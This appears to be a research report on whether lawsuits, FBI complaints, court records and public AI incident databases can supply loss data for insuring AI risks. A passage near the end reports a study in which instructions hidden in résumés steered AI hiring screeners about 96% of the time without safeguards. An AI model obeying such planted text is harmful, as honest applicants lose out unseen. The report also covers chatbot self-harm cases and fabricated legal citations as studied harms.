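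To do better, the insurer needs to know how the suits end, and most haven't ended yet. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), a running list, included 46 US copyright suits against AI companies by 30 June 2025, of which 43 were pending and three had been dropped by the plaintiffs. Suits that go to a jury can take many years. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) describes three shareholder suits, none in its AI category, that reached verdicts in the first half of 2026. Plaintiffs had filed them in 2016, 2020 and 2022, and the defendants won two. Most suits end sooner, without a verdict, but an insurer that waited for the outcome of every suit filed in 2025 could wait until the mid-2030s.

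The outcomes of these lawsuits also depend on one another. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton was tracking more than 50 pending suits between owners of intellectual property and AI developers in late 2025, according to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*. Many depend on whether training a model on copyrighted works is "fair use", which needs no permission, and Duane Morris' *VIDEO* (2026) notes that courts gave different answers in 2025. If a higher court sided with the developers, dozens of suits would lose most of their value on the same day, while a decision for the owners would make dozens expensive. An insurer would then have dozens of results on file that all came from one ruling, much like the claims that follow a single software fault.

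Even a run of dismissals would give insurers little reassurance, because Debevoise found that new information was helping owners fix the defects that had got earlier suits dismissed. By contrast, *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that a federal court in Florida let negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm, and that the parties later agreed to settle. Such a ruling can attract similar suits and raise settlement amounts without any change in how often chatbots harm people.

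### Shareholder suits

Suits by investors provide the cleanest lawsuit data. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, has used the same categories for years, counts parallel suits over the same allegations once, and knows how many listed companies could have been sued. It found 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026.

With numbers this small, the trend is easy to misjudge. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* reports 16 suits in 2025, 12 in the first half of the year and four in the second. Doubling the first-half count would have given a forecast of 24 for the year. The midyear report's projection of 30 for 2026 also doubles the first-half count.

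The breakdown by defendant is more useful to an insurer than the total. Shareholder suits solely about a company's *use* of AI numbered 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1 in the years 2020 to 2025, and 2 in the first half of 2026. The growth has come from suits against companies that develop AI, make the hardware or run the data centres. On this evidence, a retailer or bank that adopted AI faced no more risk of an AI shareholder suit in 2025 than in 2020, although adoption had grown greatly.

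The dollar figures attached to these suits measure declines in the defendants' market value, not losses. Cornerstone calculates each decline from the company's peak value during the period the suit covers. It warns that the figure does not indicate liability or potential damages, since share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the suit. The 15 suits of early 2026 total $1,349 billion by this measure, but two of them account for $1,235 billion, and the other thirteen average about $9 billion each. Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) quotes Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School on how "a small number of high-impact matters" can shape the trends.

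### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions in which someone relied on material that an AI made up, typically citations of cases that don't exist. The list held 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. An accusation by the other side is not enough. A British tracker described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it also includes suspected cases, so the two totals don't measure the same thing.

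eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that Charlotin's list had grown from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. That is about three a day. The list then reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026, which is about five a day, and it kept to five a day until October. The acceleration in that headline has therefore stopped, at least if one goes by when cases joined the list. Lawyers may have become more careful while using AI more, or judges and one cataloguer may simply be unable to process more than that.

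The article also considers whether people have just got better at spotting fake citations. It argues that this is doubtful because someone should by now have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument isn't strong, because a judge who missed a fake citation in 2024 has closed the file, and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

Court filings stay on record, so researchers can check whether the cases cited in them exist. They could draw 20,000 American filings at random from each year since 2022 and run every citation through a checker, such as the one Charlotin has built. This would estimate the true rate of fake citations per filing, including those that no judge noticed. Telling AI's inventions from ordinary typing errors would be harder, though a baseline from the years before ChatGPT would help. No other kind of AI error discussed here leaves such a complete and checkable public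 record.

The list is much weaker as a record of financial losses. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a fine of $1,000 and a compulsory three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that, in another case, a judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

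The loss includes more than penalties, because the opponent has paid someone to look for cases that don't exist, and the client may have lost an argument that a competent brief would have won. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. A lawyer's insurer would care mostly about the clients who lost and then sued for malpractice, but the list doesn't record whether that happened. It also includes many people who represented themselves and so have no malpractice insurer.

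### The FBI's figure for AI-related crime

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $893 million in AI-related losses from 22,364 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). These complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million complaints for 2025 and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

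The victim, or someone acting for the victim, files a complaint by describing the crime on a website. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels such as the type of crime and an adjusted loss. The label "AI Related" means only that the information refers to AI, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used it.

This allows both overcounting and undercounting. Someone who put savings into a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot" could count as a victim of AI-related crime even if the swindlers had no AI. Someone who wired money after a call from a cloned voice would not count if they still believed the caller was a human impostor.

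The FBI evidently thinks the second error is larger. Victims of investment scams who mentioned AI lost $632 million, while all investment scams together cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI's report says the difference demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI may well be right, because text generators are cheap and these scams depend on long conversations with many people at once. But the difference would look the same if most of the scammers had typed their own messages. The complaints alone aren't enough to tell whether AI's real share of the $20.9 billion is below 4% or several times higher.

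Commercial insurers would learn even less from the headline figure, since 71% of it is investment fraud. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the total, mostly their own savings, which a company's crime policy doesn't protect. The category closest to what such a policy covers is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. The FBI counted 135 such complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, or 1% of all losses from that crime. The 135 complaints are an eighth of the 1,082 that actuaries conventionally want.

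The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type of crime is also incomplete. It adds up to about 13,500, so some 40% of the complaints appear under no type. It is too early to see a trend, because the FBI didn't record the AI-related label in 2023 or 2024, according to its multi-year tables for older victims. The report for 2026 will allow a first comparison, but the number could rise simply because more people have heard of deepfakes and think to mention them.

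### From $600 to $1.5 billion

The amounts vary widely between cases. An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, or about 600 US dollars. The deepfake video call cost Arup £20 million, or about $25 million, roughly 40,000 times as much. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 60 times Arup's loss, to settle a copyright suit over pirated books.

Suppose an analyst collects eleven AI losses from the news: five chatbot disputes at $600 each, four penalties for invented citations at $5,000 each, one deepfake fraud at $25 million and one copyright settlement at $1.5 billion.

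| Losses included | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | $138.6 million | $5,000 |
| Without the settlement | $2.5 million | $2,800 |
| Without the settlement or the fraud | $2,556 | $600 |

The $1.5 billion copyright settlement makes up 98% of the total. Including it multiplies the mean by 55 but hardly changes the median. No average helps much, because no customer faces the average of these risks. An airline's chatbot will not lead to a settlement that large, and a developer that trained on pirated books could lose far more than $600.

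The same problem exists within a single category. The Arup fraud alone equalled more than four-fifths of the $30 million in losses from AI-related email compromise that American businesses reported to the FBI in 2025. One similar case would nearly double the total in next year's report, and a newspaper could accurately say that losses from AI payment fraud had risen sharply.

Of the three losses, only the fraud is of a kind that companies routinely insure, so the other two probably taught insurers little.

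### Which records come closest

Deepfake payment fraud provides the closest thing to a usable record of the severity of AI losses. The victim usually discovers the loss within days, knows the exact amount and has a policy that may cover it. Crime insurers therefore already hold better data than the FBI does, but they lack proof that AI was involved and a count of the payments that criminals could have diverted. The missing proof hardly affects pricing where a policy covers any kind of impersonation. It matters a great deal, however, when insurers decide whether to recommend software that detects deepfakes or a simple rule that staff call back on a known number. The callback rule would stop impostors whether or not they used AI.

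Chatbot misstatements are probably the most common of the three and the most poorly recorded. Customers often can't tell that an answer was wrong, and few would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. The companies that run the chatbots hold the conversations, so the exposure can be counted, but someone would have to find the wrong answers and work out which ones cost a customer money.

Invented citations are the most promising records for estimating how often AI losses occur. The error is easy to verify, a court has usually confirmed it, and the decision is public. An insurer of law firms could calculate a rate from these decisions because it knows how many lawyers it covers. If it covered 50,000 American lawyers and found 40 cases involving them from the past year on Charlotin's list, the rate would be 0.8 cases per 1,000 lawyer-years. Its own files would show how many of the 40 led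 to a malpractice claim and what each claim cost. Forty cases would give only a rough rate, and it would leave out every fake citation that no judge noticed. But the insurer could do the work in a few weeks with existing records, and it would have both a frequency and a cost for the same group of policyholders, which neither Testudo's 700 lawsuits nor the FBI's $893 million can provide.

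## Whether public AI incident databases can serve as loss data

Lawsuits and fraud complaints only reveal harms that someone takes to court or reports to the FBI. Several organisations try to collect AI incidents of every kind, mostly from the news, and insurers have begun to quote their totals. Allianz's press release on AI losses, for example, uses incident counts compiled at MIT. An insurer can learn a lot from these collections about what can go wrong but much less about how often it does, mainly because nobody knows how much AI use produced the recorded incidents or what share of all incidents is recorded.

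### From a news story to a record

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, said that AI "hallucinations" had caused errors in one of its court filings. The main public AI incident databases would each treat these errors differently.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, relies on contributors to submit articles through a web form and on editors to decide whether each article describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to identify a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. Citations invented by an AI system count once a lawyer has filed them with a court, but normally not if someone catches them in a private draft.

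The editor then writes a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, dates the record from the filing and names the firm as the deployer. If the firm hasn't said which AI tool it used, the editor should not guess the developer. Later articles, including any news of a fine, go into the same record. The form has fields for the people and systems involved, but none for the cost of the harm or the amount of AI use.

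The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The software processes four days of news at a time, so if a judge punished the law firm three weeks after the first stories, the monitor could count the punishment as a new event.

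The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from AIID and uses a language model to label the cause and type of risk and score the severity of the harm. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has ten types of harm, including financial loss, and a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If no article includes the amount the law firm's errors cost its client or the other side, the model has to score the financial loss without a figure.

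MITRE, an American non-profit, launched a confidential reporting scheme in April 2025. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a place for companies to report malicious acts such as tampering with a model or feeding it corrupted data. The law firm's errors would not qualify, because nobody attacked its AI. Companies could report attacks that no news story covered, which is the scheme's great advantage, but confidentiality keeps those reports out of public counts.

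### Why the counts for 2025 disagree

Published totals of AI incidents for 2025 range from a few hundred to several thousand. The news site Cybernews counted 346, according to TechRound. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362, and a count attributed to the MIT tracker is 453. The OECD monitor was adding about 330 a month, a rate of nearly 4,000 a year.

The three smaller numbers all come from AIID, so different definitions of an incident can't explain much of the gap between them. More likely, they differ because AIID's total for a past year keeps growing. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that some records added between August and October 2025 concerned events that had surfaced late. Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer in November 2022 and the tribunal ruled in 2024, but AIID's dating rules place the incident in 2022, so an early count for that year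 would have missed it. The MIT figure is 25% higher than Stanford's, as one would expect if it was counted several months later, though the two counts may also use different rules for assigning incidents to years.

This is the same delay that makes recent claims look too few. An insurer could correct for it in the same way if AIID published each year's total as it stood on successive dates.

The OECD's total is about eleven times Stanford's, partly because its monitor searches far more news in more languages. But much of the difference comes from how each database groups stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm among American users. They found 77 matching OECD entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. For 2024,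 the same process reduced eight entries to one case. The raw count rose almost tenfold between the two years, while the number of separate cases rose from one to three.

Lawsuits over a teenager's death attract months of coverage, so few other topics will have as many duplicate entries. Still, an insurer can't count an OECD entry as a separate event without reading it.

### What a rise in the count can mean

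The MIT count for 2023 is 179, so the total rose about two and a half times in two years. The number of entries is the product of three things:

Entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The table uses invented figures to show how different changes in the world could produce the same 453 entries.

| Case | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Entries |
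|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 179 | 1% | 179 |
| 2025, more use | 253 | 179 | 1% | 453 |
| 2025, more harm per use | 100 | 453 | 1% | 453 |
| 2025, more reporting | 100 | 179 | 2.53% | 453 |
| 2025, much more use, less harm per use | 1,000 | 45.3 | 1% | 453 |

An insurer that charges by use can't tell from the count how to change its price. It should keep the price the same if only use or reporting has grown, charge two and a half times as much if harm per use has grown, and cut the price by three-quarters in the last case.

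Changes in reporting could easily explain an increase of this size. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and tell someone else, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the harms that reach each step pass it, one in 64 enters the database. If publicity raised the pass rate at just two of the steps from 50% to 80%, the number of entries would grow 2.56 times, enough to turn 179 entries into 458 even if the number of harms stayed the same.

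In their study of self-harm conversations, the number of AIID entries rose while the estimated rate of harmful responses fell. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated, from figures OpenAI had published, that the number of conversations in which Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period. They put the number with a harmful response at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On those estimates, the share of conversations that had a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%.

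The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers took OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations and applied them to all such conversations on every company's chatbot. The direction of the trend is more believable but still uncertain. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use was rising while the rate of harm fell and about 10% that both were rising, and they assigned the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable".

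*Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that incidents per unit of AI use fell 80% between 2023 and 2025, but changes in reporting may also explain part of this fall. According to the report, journalists may cover fewer incidents as AI becomes routine, and this probably outweighs the extra reports from public interest in AI.

The finding that incidents grew more slowly than use holds when any single data source is removed. It does not hold when both the AIID incidents and the lawsuits are removed, leaving only disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratio of incidents to use then rises sharply, partly because the companies' data for 2023 are incomplete. The apparent improvement therefore depends on including either AIID incidents or lawsuits, and these counts vary with how readily people report or sue.

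### How many incidents the databases miss

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, capture-recapture, also works with lists. Suppose one database has 300 incidents from a given year, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database includes 60 of the first one's 300, or 20%. If it includes 20% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 1,000:

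300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The databases contain 440 different incidents between them, so they would be missing 560.

The estimate is sound only if incidents in one database are no more likely than other incidents to appear in the second. News-based databases violate this assumption because the same prominent stories reach both. Suppose the true total is 1,000 incidents, half of them prominent. The first database has 300 incidents, covering 50% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones. The second has 200, covering 35% and 5%. About 90 incidents would then appear in both, and the formula would give a total of 667, which is a third too low.

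Incidents that never reach the news are a bigger problem. If there were another 3,000 of those, neither database could include any of them, so the overlap would stay the same. The formula would still give 667, although the true total would be 4,000.

Some errors push the estimate up. If a researcher failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the two databases described them differently, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Duplicates left in the lists and differences in definition also raise it. An estimate from AIID and the OECD monitor would therefore be a reliable minimum only after someone had cleaned both lists by hand. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on many of the same sources. They cite epidemiologists' work on capture-recapture but don't use the method in their self-harm estimate.

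Insurers could make a better second list from their own claims files, which can include losses the press never reported. If an insurer had 50 claims with a confirmed AI role and found two of them in AIID, it would estimate that AIID includes 4% of such losses. With so few claims, the true figure could be from about 0.5% to 14%, but even that range would be far more informative than anything insurers have now. The result would apply only to the kinds of loss that lead to claims.

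Research on which incidents the databases capture is mostly qualitative. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include dramatic, obviously AI-related harms to English-speaking consumers, and to miss slow or diffuse ones. For example, they think databases would probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language, until the lender quietly replaces it. Stanford HAI likewise finds that AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents.

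For a commercial insurer, the worst gap in these databases is probably in their coverage of incidents inside companies. If an AI tool makes a costly error in a firm's accounts, the people who know about it have good reason not to tell a reporter.

### What the entries can tell an insurer about cost

Larger losses are more likely to become public, so the average recorded loss will be too high. Suppose there are 1,000 losses of $1,000 and ten of $1 million, and a database includes 1% of the smaller losses and half of the larger ones. The true average loss is about $10,900, but the database's fifteen entries average $334,000, about 31 times as much.

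The database understates the frequency of losses by an even larger factor than it overstates their average size, since it includes only fifteen of the 1,010 losses. But those fifteen make up 46% of the total cost, so an insurer could get a tolerable estimate of total cost from a database that badly understates frequency, provided that large losses dominate the total and somebody records the amounts.

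AIID's editors don't have to record loss amounts, and the MIT tracker's severity scores are a poor substitute. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test in which two expert reviewers rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This suggests the software is less of a problem than the task itself, which required the reviewers to work from incomplete news reports and make judgments on which reasonable people differ.

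Even perfect agreement on the scores wouldn't show how much money was lost. If one score covered losses from $100,000 to $10 million, a hundred incidents with that score could have cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion in total.

The entries also differ in how many harms they describe. In the self-harm study, AIID's twelve entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three general accounts. A language model estimated that the twelve described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two of the general accounts. A large fraud campaign can also appear twice, because AIID's editors may create one record for the campaign and another for a notable victim.

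AIID may be more helpful than an insurer's own files for identifying shared causes. Its records have a field for the AI system involved, so an insurer could find all the entries that mention the same model. But the field is often incomplete in older records, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

### Who does the counting

When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database (AIID), it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors find incidents by reading an article and deciding to submit it. If a few of the most active contributors stopped, the database's incident count could fall even as AI became more dangerous.

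New records have been added at a fairly steady rate. The latest record was number 1,116 on 23 June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025) and number 1,253 at the end of October (Atherton), an increase of about 32 a month. The total of 1,460 that Mengesha and colleagues found in the first half of 2026 implies a similar pace. Newsworthy incidents may happen at that rate, or contributors and editors may be unable to handle many more. Limited capacity may also explain the steady growth of Charlotin's list of invented citations.

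Automation avoids that limit but creates breaks in the data series when the method changes. The OECD changed its method in November 2024. In June 2025, the MIT tracker replaced its 0 to 10 severity scale with its current scale and reclassified every incident. Reclassifying kept the tracker's data consistent, but anyone who had saved the earlier scores could no longer compare them with the new ones.

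None of the collections measures exposure, so using their counts to compare companies can mislead. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), a paper on standards for incident reporting, lists the companies that appear most often in AIID as deployers. Tesla leads with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36, while OpenAI has 20. An insurer could not conclude from this that Tesla's AI is twice as risky as OpenAI's, because cars and chatbots carry different risks and the counts don't account for miles driven or conversations held. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present the counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and account for the gaps in coverage.

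### What the records are good for

Insurers drafting a policy have to anticipate losses that no one has claimed for yet, and public incident records help by describing reported events. An underwriter could take a hundred AIID records, ask which ones a draft policy would cover, and find ambiguous wording before a customer disputes a claim. For this purpose, variety matters more than completeness. About half of reported incidents involve generated video, voices or images, by the MIT AI Incident Tracker's estimate, but that matters little as long as the sample also includes software agents, hiring tools and cars.

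A single record can also correct an insurer's assumptions about severity. Arup's £20 million loss to deepfake payment fraud disproves any model that assumes such losses will never exceed $5 million. Smaller losses could not confirm that limit, however many were recorded.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, which proposes a pricing method for AI agents, makes similarly limited use of public records. It checks its list of possible losses against 10,037 entries in VCDB, a public database of cyber incidents. The paper describes this as an audit of coverage, meaning a check that the list includes the kinds of loss that occur. Its pricing experiments rely on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. Using the incident records only to check the list seems right, although the accuracy of the prices then depends on the simulation.

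Mengesha and colleagues would treat the number of recorded harms as a hard lower bound on the true number. This is reasonable for most kinds of harm, because so many go unreported. But AIID records allegations, and its editors don't judge whether each one is true, so for a rare kind of harm with a handful of disputed entries, the true number could be lower than the count.

### Proposals for better records

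Companies that build or use AI already have much of the missing information, including how often they use a system and, in many cases, what its failures cost. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they don't publish it because a candid account of how a product hurt someone would help a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor, who founded AIID, had expected companies and governments to contribute incident data, but he concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped.

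He now recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could prevent harm, and a company that did it well would have records of both exposure and cost. But the plan depends on keeping those records private, so an insurer would learn little unless it made access a condition of cover. Even then, a policyholder might fear that what it told its insurer would be disclosed in court.

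McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where they have long experience of collecting reports and companies object less. Starting there would leave out most everyday errors, such as wrong refund terms and invented citations. He also describes a bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, that would define the kinds of AI incident and open a path to federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first.

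CSIS wants a database with two reporting tracks at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which people in aviation voluntarily report safety problems. It calls this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one on which the others depend, because it would supply the missing data on loss frequency and severity. The database could supply data on severity if the reporting form asked how much was lost. Frequency is harder, because the number of voluntary reports depends on how willing people are to make them. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator. Airlines and regulators count flights, but nobody publishes a comparable count of AI use, and an incident database would not provide one.

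Laws can compel reports, but current laws cover few incidents. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or credit, must report serious incidents, as must providers of the most powerful general models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale. This could produce data on exposure, but the law doesn't prescribe how to analyse it, and insurers have no right to see it.

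California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and already in force, applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires public disclosure of the incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues mention no requirement in any of the three laws to report how much people used the system or what the incident cost.

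These laws might still bring a dangerous failure to a regulator's attention, which matters more for catastrophes than any loss rate. But they will add almost nothing to an insurer's data on everyday losses. For example, a chatbot could misquote refund terms to a million customers without triggering a report in California or New York.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their policyholders' data. This is the proposal best suited to pricing, because insurers know what they paid and how many policies they sold, as did the fire insurers who pooled their figures after 1915. The suggested fields include estimated losses, root causes and the underlying model, but not how much the AI is used. The paper suggests that insurers track usage separately with help from model providers.

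American antitrust law would let insurers pool claims data. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes its own data will give it an advantage over the others. The report argues that AI changes too fast for such an advantage to last, which may persuade some insurers to share. A shared database would still depend on policyholders reporting losses to their insurers, and they have no reason to report most everyday AI errors.

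## AI harms that never become insurance claims

Most AI harms probably never lead to an insurance claim. Some victims don't know they were harmed. Others know but lost too little to bother seeking compensation, or suffered a kind of harm for which no court would award money.

### From 100,000 harms to 38 recorded claims

Suppose AI systems harm 100,000 people in a year. For one of those harms to become a recorded AI claim, the victim has to notice it, trace it to an AI system, find it worth pursuing and have a legal remedy. The company that the victim blames must have insurance for that kind of harm, the cost must exceed its deductible, and the insurer must label the claim as AI. With invented rates for these steps, and a single rate for victims who have a remedy and use it, the calculation is:

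100,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 38

Insurers would pay about 188 claims and label 38 of them as AI-related. The 150 unlabelled claims would still raise premiums, though nobody would know why. The other 99,800 harms would not affect premiums.

Doubling any one rate doubles the count, but the lowest rates have the most room to rise. Perfect labelling would bring the count to 188. If everyone who traced a harm to AI had a remedy and used it, the count would be 750.

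The rates differ greatly between kinds of harm. The figures below are also invented, but their order of size is plausible.

| Share passing each step | Deepfake payment fraud | Biased rejection by a hiring tool | Dependence on a companion chatbot | Degraded public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 95% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Traced to AI | Not needed | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Pursued, with a legal remedy | 80% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |
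| Insured | 40% | 50% | 50% | – |
| Above the deductible | 60% | 50% | 80% | – |
| Labelled as AI | 20% | 60% | 50% | – |
| Claims per 100,000 harms | 18,240 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Labelled claims per 100,000 harms | 3,648 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Better labelling of AI-related losses would help crime insurers most, because they already hear of many frauds. It would hardly help with biased hiring, because so few victims notice the bias. Users of companion chatbots, or their families, may well notice a problem but have nothing to sue for.

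Multiplying average rates also hides the effect of severity. Victims are more likely to notice and pursue a severe harm, and the loss is more likely to exceed the deductible. Suppose 500 of the original 100,000 harms are severe, and 90% of the remaining severe cases pass at each of the five steps before labelling. They would produce about 295 claims, against 187 from the other 99,500 harms. Most of the claims in an insurer's files would come from the half a percent of harms that were severe.

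To find the remaining harms, researchers need methods that don't depend on anyone complaining.

### Hiring tools

When a hiring tool treats a job applicant unfairly, the applicant usually sees only a rejection. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they were all using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

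*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants played online games made by the vendor pymetrics, whose software then either recommended them or did not. American regulators normally look closer when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

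The researchers then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed, and these received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If selection rates had been equal, the software would have recommended another 11,513 of them.

None of these applicants could easily make a claim on their own. In the pooled figures, the software rejected 47.5% of Black applicants and would have rejected 41.7% at the White rate. So about 12% of the rejected Black applicants were rejected because of the gap, but nobody can tell which ones. A civil court usually requires a cause to be more likely than not, and a 12% chance is well short of that. Under discrimination law, groups can rely on statistics instead, but someone first has to obtain the data, and these researchers needed an agreement with the vendor to get it.

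The audit is limited evidence of harm. Only 40% of applicants stated their race. An employer may also defend a test that predicts job performance, and the researchers did not check whether the games do. They also note that replacing the software with people would not eliminate discrimination, since an earlier field experiment that sent made-up résumés to large American employers found discrimination against applicants with Black-sounding names at 7% of positions.

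Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. This seems harder to blame on ordinary hiring, because rejections in the field experiment matched what would be expected from independent decisions. Being rejected everywhere seriously harms an applicant, even though each employer has made only one unremarkable decision.

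The pymetrics models predate today's language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, asking each model whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points.

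This test measures a model's response to a name under one prompt, and a finished hiring product may behave differently. It also shows how little an individual applicant could notice, since even GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, and a real applicant cannot see how the model would have answered under a different name. By the time a claim over the 2023 model reached an insurer, the employer might be using a model with the opposite bias or none.

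*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no name bias, including for Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model compared two candidates, its choice depended on which résumé came first. Instructions hidden in a résumé also worked about 96% of the time in the least protected set-up, and less than 6% of the time once the system clearly separated résumé text from its own rules. An honest candidate who lost a place to someone with a hidden instruction would have no way of finding out.

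### Persuasion and public information

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. Elite debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for hours, moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

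These experiments measure the effect of a conversation meant to change someone's mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a less obvious method on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 21 points.

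A shift of 1 percentage point is nearly harmless to each user, but among 10 million users it would mean 100,000 changed answers. People whose minds have changed don't normally feel injured, and even if they did, they would have no bill to show an insurer.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that nobody has found evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That counts against very large effects, but small ones would be hard to detect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Pollsters would need about 39,000 people in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change, and they still couldn't tell whether chatbots had caused it.

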